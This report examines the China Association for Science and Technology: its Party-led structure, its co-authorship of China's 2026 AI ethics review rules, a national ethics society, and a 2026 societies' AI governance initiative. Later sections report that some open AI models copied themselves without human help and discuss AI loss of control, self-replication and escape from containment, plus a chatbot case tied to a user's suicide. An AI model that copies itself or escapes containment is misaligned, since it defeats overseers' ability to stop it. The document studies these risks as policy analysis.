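# The China Association for Science and Technology and the Governance of AI Ethics

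## What the association is and how the Communist Party leads it

The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST; 中国科学技术协会, or 中国科协) is the umbrella body of China's scientific societies. It links more than 200 national learned societies with a network of provincial and local associations, and through them it reaches millions of scientists and engineers. CAST is a people's organization, as are the official trade union federation and the Communist Youth League. Each of these organizations formally represents a social group, in CAST's case scientists and engineers, under the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party, and is neither a ministry nor an independent association.

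Most of CAST's work has little to do with AI. It organizes academic exchange, popularizes science, gives prizes and advises officials. But it is also one of the ten bodies responsible for China's 2026 rules on AI ethics review, and it helped found a national ethics society. Sixteen of its societies issued a statement on global AI governance in April 2026, a month after CAST began a boycott of NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. Most accounts of this work come from CAST or Chinese state media, and they report officials' decisions but seldom how officials debated them.

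### History

In 1950, soon after the founding of the People's Republic, Chinese scientists set up two national bodies. The All-China Federation of Natural Science Societies served researchers, and the All-China Association for Science Popularization promoted science to the public. The two merged in September 1958 to form CAST, which still does both jobs. The Cultural Revolution (1966–1976) disrupted most of its work. CAST revived in March 1980, when it held its second national congress, 22 years after the first, and the physicist Zhou Peiyuan became its head.

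CAST officials have given different accounts of China's early scientific societies. In *中国科协发展的回顾与思考* (2016), a history written for CAST's journal, Wang Chunfa, then at CAST, traced the country's modern scientific societies to students whom the Qing government sent abroad, where they found learned societies flourishing. He Junke, who runs CAST today, wrote in People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, that the early societies fell short because they lacked state support and a social base (*坚定走中国特色社会主义群团发展道路 团结动员广大科技工作者建功“十五五”*, 2026). In his account, the right path began in 1940, when the Party founded a natural science society in the area it then controlled in the north-west. His article, published two weeks before CAST's 2026 congress, calls Party leadership the highest political principle of everything CAST and its societies do.

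### Structure and appointments

CAST's English-language profile, *About Us*, states that the association has 210 national member societies, which are learned societies such as the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence. That figure dates back to at least 2020, when it appeared in the description of CAST's booth at the UN's Internet Governance Forum (IGF). CAST official Qin Jiuyi gave a newer count of 218 in slides for the International Science Council (Qin (2025), in *ISC-CHINA How we organized for ISC*).

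On paper, authority runs upward from the members. A National Congress meets every five years and elects a National Committee, which elects the chairman, the vice-chairs and a Standing Committee. A small Secretariat handles daily business. The most recent round of appointments took place in July 2026. Gao (2026), in *中国科协第十一次全国代表大会闭幕*, reported the committee election, and CPPCC's *Wang Guangqian elected chairman of CAST National Committee* (2026) covers the posts that followed. (The CPPCC is the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the state's top political advisory body, in which CAST has seats of its own.)

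| Body or post | Who fills it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| National Committee | The National Congress | 348 members |
| Chairman | The National Committee | Wang Guangqian |
| Vice-chairs | The National Committee | 16 people, among them He Junke |
| Standing Committee | The National Committee | 56 members |
| First secretary of the Secretariat | The chairman nominates, the Standing Committee approves | He Junke |
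| Secretary of the Party group | The Party's central leadership | He Junke, in post since May 2023 |

The last row matters most because the Party group, or "leading Party members group" (党组), is the committee through which the Party directs an organization from inside. Under Party rules, its members are appointed from above, not elected by CAST. He Junke, who had headed the Communist Youth League, came to CAST in 2023, midway between two congresses. He had been running the association for three years when the Standing Committee approved his nomination as first secretary.

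The rest of the Secretariat also overlaps with the Party group. Before the congress, CAST's *About Us* listed six leaders, five of whom sat on the Party group. The exception was Meng Qinghai, a member of the Jiusan Society, one of the eight minor parties that accept Communist leadership. Zhang (2026), in *中国科协产生新一届领导机构，王光谦当选主席*, listed the six members of the new Secretariat, four of whom (He Junke, Feng Shenhong, Wang Jinzhan and Zhou Wenbiao) were on the Party group in the earlier roster. The Secretariat makes most of the decisions. The outgoing Secretariat passed CAST's (2026) revised rules for a scheme to support doctoral students at its 117th meeting, while the National Congress meets once over the same period.

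For twenty years, CAST's chairman has been an eminent scientist from outside the Communist Party's own hierarchy, while a Party secretary has managed the association. The current chairman, Wang Guangqian, a 64-year-old hydraulics scientist, succeeded Wan Gang, who had held the post for a decade, according to Caixin's *Hydraulics Scientist Tapped to Lead China's Top Science Association* (2026). The biography in Hong Kong China News Agency's *王光謙當選中國科協主席* (2026) describes Wang as an academician, a vice-chairman of the CPPCC and a senior leader of the China Democratic League, another of the minor parties. The two previous chairmen, Wan and Han Qide, also led minor parties.

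Few of these leaders have a background relevant to AI. Wan Gang, an automotive engineer, was minister of science and technology when the State Council issued its national AI plan in 2017. Huai Jinpeng, the Party secretary from 2017 to 2021, is a computer scientist who left to become education minister. Liao Xiangke, a designer of the Tianhe supercomputers, is probably the new vice-chair whose work is closest to AI.

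### Party leadership in practice

CAST answers directly to the Party's Central Secretariat, which carries out the Politburo's day-to-day work. Unlike a ministry, it does not answer to the State Council, China's cabinet.

On 8 July Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee and the Central Secretariat, addressed the congress on behalf of the Party centre. According to Xinhua's *中国科协第十一次全国代表大会举行第二次全体会议* (2026), he told the associations to put political guidance first, mobilize scientists behind the new five-year plan, extend their organization into emerging fields, and govern the societies strictly. He also told Party committees and governments at every level to strengthen their leadership of the associations. Three days later the new chairman promised that CAST's service will follow wherever the Party deploys its central work, Liu reported for Xinhua in *王光谦当选中国科协第十一届全国委员会主席* (2026).

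The Party group then met on 13 July, chaired by He Junke, and made studying Xi Jinping's speech and Cai's address an important political task for associations at every level (Gao (2026), in *中国科协党组研究深入学习宣传贯彻“科协十一大”精神工作*). It met again on 30 October to relay the decisions of a Central Committee plenum on Party discipline. Dai (2026), in *中国科协党组传达学习党的二十届五中全会精神*, reported that the whole Party group and Secretariat attended, and that the meeting tied the plenum's decisions to the corrections CAST must make after a Party centre inspection. The Party centre therefore picks CAST's managers, instructs them and inspects their work.

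This does not prove that the centre dictates each decision. Cai's instructions are broad, and a Party group that has to "mobilize scientists" has considerable freedom to choose how. He Junke's article also describes CAST as reporting scientists' views to the Party as well as conveying the Party's views to them. CAST lists defending scientists' "legitimate rights and interests" among its tasks. Public accounts document communication from the Party far better than communication to it.

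### Why "non-governmental" misleads

CAST describes itself in English as China's "largest non-governmental organization of scientific and technological professionals", which Qin shortened to "China's largest sci-tech NGO". The label is useful abroad, where CAST has held consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council since 2004 and represents Chinese science in international bodies whose members are mostly academies and learned societies.

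The label is correct only in the narrow sense that CAST is not an organ of the state. CAST does not pick its own leaders and cannot oppose the government, as the usual sense of the label would imply. In an article for Chinese readers, He Junke defines it as the unified national organization of scientists and engineers "under the Party's leadership". He also urges the societies to shed bureaucratic habits and their dependence on administration, which suggests that the habits are common.

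The local associations describe their status more plainly. The Beijing Association for Science and Technology calls itself a people's organization led by the city's Party committee in its 2026 budget. The Guizhou Association for Science and Technology, in the south-west, is a public institution with the rank of a provincial department, and it manages its staff by reference to the civil service law. These bodies have had little visible role in AI governance so far. Guizhou's list of seven duties includes academic exchange and campaigns against cults and pseudoscience, but does not mention AI or ethics.

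### Member societies and their supervisory unit

CAST has power over many national learned societies because it is their supervisory unit (业务主管单位), the official body that sponsors them and oversees their conduct. A social organization that registers with the Ministry of Civil Affairs normally needs such a unit.

The China Instrument and Control Society (2026) is a typical case. Founded in 1979, it has more than 50,000 individual members and describes itself as a voluntary, non-profit body. It names CAST as its supervisory unit and the China Machinery Industry Federation as its host body, the institution it is attached to. It publishes a yearly budget in the same format as a government department. It also writes group standards, which are voluntary technical standards that a society issues in its own name.

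The clearest example of this supervision is in Shanghai, where the city's association runs a service centre for its societies. *上海市2026年市级单位预算* lists the centre's duties as Party building in the societies, supervision of their finances, review for the annual inspection, and changes of leadership. These powers suggest that a supervisor seldom needs to give orders about a particular statement or standard, because a society's officers know who will review their accounts and their next election. However, the list contains no example of the powers being used.

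Two other features bind the societies more closely to the Party. The first is the Party's presence inside them. CAST reported in its organization-building plan for 2021–2025 that Party organizations and Party work now covered all the societies. The second is the principle of "one field, one society" (一业一会), under which the state recognizes a single national society for each field. He Junke says this principle prevents disorderly competition and obliges the societies to put the national interest first. It also makes it hard for scientists who dislike their society's position to register a rival society.

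CAST also hands out benefits. In 2024 it offered 310 young researchers 100,000 yuan a year each for three years, with AI among the fields it favoured, and chose the societies that would select them. It expected societies to support about 400 more from their own funds (CAST, 2024). CAST (2025) reports that it also held 71 seminars that year on "national conditions", a form of political education, for more than 4,400 leading researchers.

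CAST spends 31 million yuan of state funds a year on the 310 grants. Guizhou's association likewise gets all its funding from the provincial budget. These examples suggest that CAST probably relies heavily on public money, but they don't show how large its national budget is or what share of it the state provides.

### The July 2026 congress and AI

The association's eleventh congress opened on 8 July 2026 in Beijing, at a joint meeting with the national science awards and the assemblies of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering. According to Xinhua's summary of Xi Jinping's speech there, *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026), Xi mentioned AI once, listing it with quantum technology and the life sciences as frontier fields in which the state should coordinate its planning of major projects. Separately, Xi called for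 stronger governance of "sci-tech ethics and security", with clear ethical standards for key areas and better risk assessment, early warning and emergency response. Science and technology ethics (科技伦理) is the official term for the values and rules of conduct that research and development must follow.

Xi asked CAST to carry out its standing mission, the "four services": to serve scientists and engineers, innovation-driven development, the public's scientific literacy, and sound policymaking by the Party and government. He did not assign ethics work to CAST in particular. Ethics is not a separate service, but it can fit under the first and last of the four. The work is not new to CAST, whose profile already included "scientific ethics" among eleven major tasks when Wan Gang was chairman.

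On 10 July the congress amended CAST's charter and adopted a development plan for 2026–2030. Gao reported that the amendment reflects "new theoretical and practical results" of CAST's reforms, and that the plan sets key indicators and measures for building a strong country in science and technology. Gao's report includes no provision on AI or ethics from either text, so it is unclear whether the congress changed CAST's mandate in this area.

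He Junke's article is a better guide to what the leadership wants, although it too never mentions AI. He Junke writes that the societies should make sure scientists in China observe research ethics. They should also found international organizations, place Chinese scientists in senior posts there, and increase China's influence over research agendas, technical standards and the making of ethics rules.

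## Its part in the AI ethics review rules and the national ethics society

China built its rules on AI ethics review in three steps, with general Opinions in 2022, Measures for all fields of research in 2023 and Measures for AI in 2026. CAST co-authored both sets of Measures and the 2025 draft of the AI Measures, but this has not given it power over AI projects. Companies and universities review their own projects, and ministries and provinces organize a second check on the riskiest. CAST exerts influence mainly through scientific societies, which may write guidelines, help draft standards and train people. Since November 2026 these have included a national ethics society that CAST supervises.

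### From the 2022 Opinions to the 2026 Measures

The framework dates from March 2022, when the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued their *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*. The *Opinions* made universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies responsible for ethics in their work, and required those in AI, medicine and the life sciences to set up ethics committees. A National Science and Technology Ethics Commission guides the system, and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) runs its secretariat.

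The two offices gave scientific societies a supporting role, which was to draw scientists into ethics work, promote self-discipline in their fields and explain ethics to the public. The offices also called for a national society for science and technology ethics. They did not mention CAST by name.

CAST first appears as an author in 2023, when MOST and nine other bodies turned the principles into a procedure for all fields, the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023). CAST is ninth in the list of ten, after the national academies and before a committee of the Central Military Commission. According to the official notice of 7 September 2023, the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission had approved the text. The Measures require outside experts to re-examine seven kinds of high-risk research, three of which concern algorithms, automated decisions or systems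 that join people and machines.

In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published draft rules covering only AI, the *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025), written by eleven bodies including CAST. Ten bodies issued the final version, the trial Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (the 2026 Measures). The culture ministry and the financial regulator dropped out, the education ministry joined, and CAST stayed. The Chinese text is dated 20 March 2026, and MIIT published it in early April. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) called the ten issuers "government departments", although CAST is not a government department.

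The final text is somewhat stricter than the draft. The draft required an ethics committee only where an organization had "the necessary prerequisites", and the final version drops that condition. It also makes privacy a separate heading of the review and bars an outside centre from re-examining a project it has already reviewed. Neither text shows which body asked for which change, so CAST's contribution to the drafting is unknown.

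### A companion chatbot under the 2026 Measures

Suppose a private company wants to build a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner and strongly affects its users' emotions. The project needs an ethics review because the 2026 Measures cover AI research and development that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, or life and health, among other things.

| Step | Time limit | Who decides | Possible part for CAST |
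|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting the application | None | The company's ethics committee | None |
| First review | 30 days, longer in complex cases | The committee | None |
| Expert re-examination | 30 days | A panel that the provincial authority sets up | Scientists from its societies may serve |
| Final decision | None | The committee, on the basis of the panel's opinion | None |
| Follow-up | At least every six months, as a rule | The committee | None |
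| Punishing violations | None | The agencies that enforce existing laws | None |

The project leader applies to the company's own ethics committee for review. According to the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, the application must describe the algorithms, data sources, tests and intended users, and include a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a written promise to respect ethics and research integrity. A company without a suitable committee can hire a service centre, which a local authority or ministry sets up through an existing institution and then supervises. A CAST institute or society could perhaps host such a centre, but CAST cannot create one on its own authority.

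The company sets up the ethics review committee, which needs at least seven members under the 2023 Measures, some of them from outside the company. The members must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. The quorum for a meeting is five members. *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, wrongly gives this quorum as the size of the committee. The 2023 Measures also require two-thirds of those present to agree, so if five attend, four must vote in favour.

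The members judge the chatbot on human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. In the commentary *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun expect well-being and controllability to matter most for emotional AI (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A committee would ask whether the algorithm could harm users' mental health, and whether its emotional influence could get out of control. It can then approve the project, refuse it, or send it back for changes and a new review. The company's developers may appeal within three working days, but only to the same committee.

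Outside experts must then re-examine certain projects that pass. The first entry on the 2026 list of such projects covers "human–machine integration systems" with a strong effect on people's behaviour, emotions, or life and health. Duan and colleagues think that human-like AI is very probably on the list, though their example for this entry is a companion robot. A text-only chatbot is a less certain case. Under the 2023 Measures, the company's own committee decides whether a project belongs on the list.

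MIIT and MOST write the list and can change it "together with relevant departments", which may include CAST, though the ten issuers did not name it there. A private company applies to its provincial authority, while a centrally owned enterprise applies to the responsible ministry. The panel needs at least five experts, from the technical field and from subjects such as ethics and law. They check whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable, and two-thirds of the whole panel must agree. Some of them will probably belong to CAST's societies, since the rules require technical experts of high academic standing, but they would serve as individuals chosen by the province.

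The company must register an approved project of this kind on a national platform that MOST built, and report on it every year. Its committee checks the chatbot twice as often as an ordinary project and can suspend or end the work. If the risks change greatly, the company must repeat the review and the re-examination. Geopolitechs compares this continuing oversight to the regulation of medicines. The comparison makes the system look better than it is, because the committee, unlike a medicines regulator, works for the company it oversees.

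Article 26 may remove the outside experts altogether. It exempts a project from re-examination if the state already requires registration, filing or approval for it, with ethics compliance as a condition. MIIT's science and technology department presents the exemption as a way to reduce companies' compliance burden.

Companion chatbots are a likely case. On 10 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and four other bodies published separate rules for human-like AI services. CAST is not among the five bodies listed by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The rules require a company to carry out a security assessment when it launches such a service. Duan and colleagues conclude that a company that has completed the assessment and filed its algorithm may skip the expert panel if the filing process makes ethics a condition of approval. They do not establish that it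 does. If it does, filing with the internet regulator would replace the expert check for one of the products that seem to need it most.

CAST is absent from these steps partly because most of the powers belong to provincial authorities or to "relevant competent departments", which the 2026 Measures define as departments under the State Council. CAST answers instead to the Party's Central Secretariat. Article 29 uses looser wording and lets each department supervise reviews within its own "system", so CAST may have some responsibility for institutions it runs itself, though it would have none for the chatbot company.

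### What the rules leave to scientific societies

The 2026 Measures give societies five kinds of work:

- **Standards (Article 4):** helping to write, test and promote AI ethics standards, including group standards.
- **Research (Article 6):** studying how to review AI projects, and developing technical means to prevent ethical risks.
- **Public education (Article 7):** teaching the public about AI ethics.
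- **Training (Article 8):** running courses and preparing specialists.
- **Guidelines (Article 34):** writing specific norms and guidelines for ethics review in their own fields.

On standards, research and training, the rules mention the societies alongside universities, hospitals and companies. Only the articles on public education and guidelines single them out. The language is permissive throughout, with the authorities "encouraging" and "supporting" the societies, which "may" write guidelines. No article requires a review committee to follow what the societies write.

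Guidelines could still matter. A committee may have to decide within 30 days whether a chatbot's emotional influence is acceptable, and the 2026 Measures give it six broad headings but no thresholds. If a respected society publishes a detailed test, many committees will probably use it because it is easier to defend than one of their own. SESEC likewise expects AI ethics standards to multiply quickly, because the system depends on standards that mostly do not exist yet. CAST's signature most likely commits it to promoting the rules among its societies, though the text does not state this duty explicitly.

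The ministries have continued to lead since April. In May 2026 MIIT started a pilot programme in the provinces that host national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Provinces will refine their review rules, help organizations set up committees, test service centres and turn the experience into technical standards. MIIT also wants a national network to monitor ethical risks. Xinhua's summary does not mention CAST, but its societies would be well suited to the work on standards and training.

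MOST also issued guidelines on robot ethics on 30 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). Under the guidelines, developers should mark robots clearly as robots, make sure that people can interrupt them, and prevent emotional manipulation of children, the elderly and people with disabilities. Article 34 allows a society to write guidelines of this kind for a single field, but in this case a ministry wrote them.

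### The national ethics society

The China Society for Science and Technology Ethics (中国科技伦理学会) held its founding meeting at Fudan University in Shanghai on 27 November 2026, three days before MOST issued the robot guidelines. Its first president is Mei Hong, a computer scientist and member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He told Xinhua that the society would connect the natural sciences, engineering, the humanities and the social sciences. It will also work on ethics norms and standards, give professional advice, train people, promote academic integrity and cooperate with foreign partners, according to Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026). Xinhua's Chinese-language report adds that CAST is the society's supervisory unit and that the secretariat is at Fudan.

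These tasks closely match the work that the 2026 Measures leave to societies. The society, which CAST will oversee, can therefore write guidelines for ethics review under Article 34. This gives CAST a more direct role in AI ethics than its place on a list of ten issuers does, but the role is untested because the society has only just begun work.

The society was founded four years and eight months after the two general offices called for it. A year before its founding, in November 2025, the society organized the Third China Science and Technology Ethics Forum at Fudan while still "in preparation". *Ethics in the AI Era* (2025), from the Fudan think tank Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG), reports that Wang Jinzhan, a member of CAST's Party group and Secretariat, used the forum to urge faster progress towards founding the society. His appeal suggests that CAST either could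 not settle the matter alone or had not made it a priority. Neither Xinhua nor the think tank explains the delay.

### The CAST-Fudan institute and its view of superintelligence

CAST had moved faster on research, opening a joint institute with Fudan in November 2022, eight months after the Opinions. The CAST-FDU Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future says it has eight full-time researchers and five postdoctoral fellows, who study the ethics of AI, biomedicine and neurotechnology. It publishes a journal, *Technoethics Inquiry*, and supports a master's programme in applied ethics.

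The institute also advises officials. It reports that an internal policy journal printed its recommendations on regulating large language models, and that MOST "formally accepted" its ethical guidelines for AI in medical research and clinical practice. The second claim is the best evidence that work backed by CAST has reached a rule-making ministry, but the institute does not say whether MOST adopted any of the text. The institute has also helped develop Mirror (一鉴), an AI agent that assists ethics reviewers, and has tried it at Fudan and an affiliated hospital. Such a tool could spread the institute's reading of the rules to many committees.

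More than 400 people attended the 2025 forum, which the institute co-hosted. Yang Min, a Fudan professor, reported that 11 of 32 openly available AI models could copy themselves without human help, which he treated as a warning that people could lose control of AI. Zheng Qinghua, the Party secretary of Tongji University, argued that aligning AI with human values must work in both directions, with developers training AI on human feedback and people adapting to working with machines.

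The institute's most ambitious work on AI came out in July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In the report *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (2026), Yang Qingfeng and colleagues argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will break the usual approach to risk, which is to identify a danger, estimate its probability and severity, and then manage it. They reject the three assumptions behind that approach: that AI develops smoothly, that its abilities and risks fall into neat levels, and that it remains a tool.

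They think the deepest risks develop within the relationship between a person and an AI. They call these "spherical" risks, after the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who holds that people become who they are inside shared spaces such as a family or a nation. Their main example is an American who became emotionally attached to Google's Gemini chatbot and died by suicide two months later. The user's father has sued Google. They describe the relationship as a closed "bubble" in which only the person had feelings and the AI could bear no responsibility. The danger built up over many conversations, so a single estimate made in advance would have missed it.

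This is a serious objection to the 2026 Measures, because their procedure for a companion chatbot starts by assessing how likely and severe the risks are. The follow-up reviews only partly answer it, since six months is three times as long as that relationship lasted.

Their proposed remedy, "intelligent contracts" between people and machines, is less convincing. Software would watch for ethical friction, suspend a disputed action and hand the decision to people. An "ethicist AI" would draw up the contracts, and CGAIG's summary of the report (2026) adds an ethics committee to keep the final decision in human hands. But a contract normally needs two parties that can keep a promise, and the team accepts that AI is not a subject in the legal or ethical sense. The team replies that the contract would manage the relationship itself and would not exchange rights for duties, which leaves open who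 would be responsible for a breach. The team had presented the idea at the Shanghai Forum in April, in CGAIG's *Fudan Think Tank Report Intelligent-Contract Ethics* (2026).

The report also has a political purpose. It sorts ethical issues by their effect on innovation and names building a strong country in science and technology as the final goal. It places justice and the digital divide among the issues that hinder innovation and calls for caution in handling them. That priority is close to CAST's own, but the report is not a statement of CAST policy. Its cover names the Fudan institute and the think tank, not CAST.

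### Research integrity and the philosophers of science

CAST's rules on research integrity are older than its work on AI. Its 2017 code of conduct for scientists opposes fabricated data, plagiarism and papers by ghostwriters. The code predates chatbots that can write papers and does not mention them, though its objection to ghostwriting might seem to extend to their use.

Scholars connected to CAST disagree about how much of academic writing AI should do. At the 2025 forum, Wang Guoyu, who directs the CAST-Fudan institute, discussed the question with Yuan Zhenguo of East China Normal University, which had caused a dispute by inviting papers written mainly by AI. CGAIG reported that Yuan defended the invitation as an experiment in what AI can create and how people can guide it. The new ethics society may have to take a position, since academic integrity is one of its tasks.

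CAST already had a member society for the philosophy of science and technology, the Chinese Society for Dialectics of Nature, whose subject includes AI ethics. Xinhua's reports on the founding of the national ethics society do not explain how the two societies will divide the work under the principle of "one field, one society".

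## The AI societies it oversees and their 2026 governance initiative

The member society most focused on AI is the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence (CAAI), which researchers founded in 1981 in Changsha, Hunan province. According to Guangdong University of Technology, CAAI is the only national academic association in its field. The Ministry of Civil Affairs authorized it, Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications hosts it, and it is a full member of CAST. It has no regulatory power, and the OECD policy database entry *Chinese Association for AI* (2025) classes it as a non-binding network.

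CAST's 2023 rules for member bodies, the *中国科学技术协会团体会员管理办法*, require each member to accept CAST's leadership, carry out its decisions and complete the tasks it assigns. In return, members can apply for CAST's project money and nominate scientists for prizes, talent schemes and posts in international organizations. They may also criticize CAST's work, but the rules give them no way to refuse a decision, and a society that wants to leave needs the approval of CAST's Standing Committee.

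### What CAST controls and what a society decides

The division of powers is set out in CAST's *中国科学技术协会全国学会组织通则* (2019), the general rules for national societies, which apply to CAAI as a member.

| Matter | The society's part | CAST's part |
|---|---|---|
| Congress, every four or five years | Prepares it and elects a council | Approves the preparations, then the meeting itself |
| Change of president or vice-president | The council proposes it and later votes | Approves it before the vote |
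| Secretary-general | The president nominates, the council agrees | Receives notice |
| Committees and other branches | The council sets them up and closes them | Receives notice |
| Internal rules and staff | The council and the secretary-general decide | None |
| Party organization | Forms one within the council | Leads it through CAST's own Party committee for societies |

CAST has the most power over the choice of leaders. It approves a change of president before the council votes, so it can block a candidate without this showing in the result. The rules also require "a considerable proportion" of Party members on the council, but they reserve three-quarters of its seats for working scientists and engineers.

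Party work also extends below the council, to the societies' branches. *中国科协所属全国学会分支机构党的工作小组工作指南*, a guide for CAST's societies, recommends a Party group of three to seven people in each branch, normally led by the branch's chair. A branch that neglects Party work cannot pass its evaluation.

CAST also checks the societies every year. According to its *全国学会年检、换届工作提示* (2021), CAST conducts the first review of each society it supervises, then the Ministry of Civil Affairs audits a tenth of them and decides the results. Since January 2026, the ministry's *社会团体年度检查办法* (2025) has required the societies to report on their Party organization and Party work during the annual check.

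CAST has less control over the societies' money. Societies are funded by membership fees, donations, grants and income from services, and the 2019 rules protect their ownership of what they earn. CAST can still inspect their accounts. In August 2018, after the Party centre had inspected CAST itself, CAST issued a notice giving each society until the end of September to check its own books and report. CAST promised spot checks and said it would publicly criticize societies that treated the review as a formality.

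CAST officials first talk to a badly run society, then order it to improve, warn it and finally expel it. A society under penalty cannot apply for CAST's project money. For serious violations, CAST can ask the ministry to cancel the registration of a society it supervises. *关于进一步推动中国科协学会创新发展的意见*, a CAST policy paper on the societies' development, describes CAST's approach as active guidance combined with strict regulation and says the societies are not international enough.

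### The computer and automation societies

The China Computer Federation (CCF) is more democratic than CAST's general rules require. Its charter, *中国计算机学会章程* (2023), commits it to promoting "fairness, independence and innovation". The members' congress elects the president directly for a single four-year term, whereas CAST's rules would let the council choose the president and would normally allow two terms.

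Under the same charter, the federation accepts the Party's overall leadership and has CAST as its supervisory unit. The congress can amend the charter by a two-thirds vote, but amendments take effect only after CAST agrees and the ministry approves them. The federation can therefore run its conferences, journals and committees as it likes, but it cannot amend its charter to end CAST's supervision without CAST's consent.

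The Chinese Association of Automation, founded in 1961, is older than CAAI and has more than 80,000 individual members, over 300 member organizations and 63 technical committees. Its listed honours include an award from CAST for Party building and one for publishing journals. Party work is a duty for societies of this kind, and it also contributes to their standing with CAST, their supervisor.

### CAAI's ethics committee

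CAAI took up AI ethics well before CAST had a formal role in the rules. In January 2019, Xinhua's *AI association to draft ethics guidelines* (2019) reported that CAAI had set up a committee to draft ethics guidelines for AI development in China. CAAI chose Chen Xiaoping, a professor at the University of Science and Technology of China whose laboratory built the service robot KeJia, to lead the committee. Chen argued that AI needs separate treatment because many AI applications, unlike other technologies, can act autonomously.

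CAST's rules on branches let a society's own council create such committees, so CAAI probably did not need CAST's permission. CAAI set up the committee three years before the Party and the State Council issued their Opinions on ethics, and seven years before the 2026 Measures. The case shows that a society can start work on a subject before the centre tells it to, although CAAI was not working against official policy, since the government already had a national AI plan.

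### Who organized and signed the Societies' Initiative

CAST's own media channel reported that CAAI and fifteen other bodies drafted the Initiative of 13 April 2026 "under the organization of CAST". An association of youth science educators (中国青少年科技教育工作者协会) reposted the report the same day. Digital Watch's *China science groups release global AI governance initiative* instead names the organizer as the China Science and Technology Policy Research Association, apparently another English name for the science policy society among the signatories. The two accounts are compatible if CAST commissioned the work and the policy society managed the release. CAST's account of its own role is the better evidence, and it means the Initiative was not a spontaneous appeal by sixteen independent groups.

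The full list of signatories appears in a copy posted by the Hangzhou Digital Economy Federation (2026).

| Field | Signatories |
|---|---|
| AI, computing and automation | CAAI; China Computer Federation; Chinese Association of Automation; China Simulation Federation |
| Electronics, communications and instruments | Chinese Institute of Electronics; China Institute of Communications; China Instrument and Control Society |
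| Images and graphics | China Society of Image and Graphics; China Graphics Society |
| Cryptography and command systems | Chinese Association for Cryptologic Research; Chinese Institute of Command and Control |
| Science policy and journals | Chinese Association for Science of Science and S&T Policy Research; China Editology Society of Science Periodicals |
| Bodies with international names | International Society for Digital Earth; World Robot Cooperation Organization; International Coalition of Intelligent Manufacturing |

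No foreign national society signed the initiative. Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* (2026) describes all sixteen signatories as affiliated with CAST, although the last three names suggest a wider membership. The official English title, "Initiative of the Global Science and Technology Society on AI Governance", is also misleading because "global" describes AI governance in the Chinese title, not the societies.

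Engineers' societies dominate the list, although much of the text is about ethics. The philosophers' society, the Chinese Society for Dialectics of Nature, is not on it.

### The five parts

The Initiative addresses AI research more than AI products. In the first part, on benefits, the societies make human well-being the guiding principle of academic research on AI. They encourage researchers to collect examples of AI that helps the public and can work elsewhere, and to share the results fairly. They also ask researchers to respect each country's history, social system and path of development.

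In the second part, on safety, the societies want ethics built into the whole life cycle of research and "academic ethical review mechanisms" to become standard and routine. This matches what the 2026 Measures encourage societies to do. The societies also promise to conduct joint research on safety, use lawful sources of data, and respect intellectual property and personal information.

In the third part, on fairness, the societies defend every country's right to take part in AI research and choose its own rules. They oppose "technological hegemony, academic barriers, exclusive 'small circles'" and unreasonable monopolies. The complaint about academic barriers stemmed from a recent dispute with NeurIPS, which CAST and several societies had begun boycotting in late March. Xinhua ended its report on the Initiative with that dispute. The societies also propose helping developing countries through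 joint research, training and shared platforms.

In the fourth part, on cooperation, the societies plan to work with foreign academic institutions, governments and international organizations on risk, ethics rules and the mutual recognition of standards, which would let one country accept tests done under another's standard. They also call for a new international institution. In the fifth part, on communication, they call on societies to teach the public what AI can do now and what risks it may bring, and on journals to check the ethics of the papers they publish. They also promise more discussion of how AI changes research.

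The fifth part is probably the easiest for them to carry out, because they already publish journals and popularize science. The fourth depends mostly on governments.

### Loss of control, self-replication and escape

The passage of most interest for AI safety, in the second part, divides risks into two groups. The "immediate" risks are algorithmic abuse, disinformation, privacy leaks and the manipulation of models. The others are "potential systemic risks like AI loss of control, self-replication, and autonomous escape".

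The societies do not define these terms. In the usual sense, people lose control of an AI system when they can no longer direct or stop it. A system replicates itself when it makes working copies without human help, and it escapes when it leaves the computing environment meant to contain it. Either self-replication or escape could lead to loss of control, since a system running on machines its developers do not know about is hard to shut down.

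The societies for computing, automation and AI signed this passage, so their shared agenda includes scenarios that some researchers dismiss as speculation, alongside fraud and privacy. The passage is also consistent with Yang Min's finding, presented at the 2025 ethics forum, that some open models can already copy themselves. If that finding is right, the passage understates the problem by calling self-replication only "potential".

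The societies propose a weak response. They want to "explore" systems for assessing and monitoring risks, giving early warning and jointly preventing harm. They do not say which models to test, what result would count as dangerous, or who should stop a project that fails, so a laboratory could endorse the passage without changing its experiments.

The English version is also slightly stronger than the Chinese. It promises that AI "always remains under human control", while the Chinese calls for keeping technological development within a range that humans *can* control (人类可控范围). The Chinese wording would allow a system to act without supervision as long as people could still step in.

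### The call for an institution within the United Nations

The societies also want to help advance the creation of an international body for AI governance under the UN. They do not specify its form, which could be an agency with inspectors, a forum for setting standards or a small secretariat.

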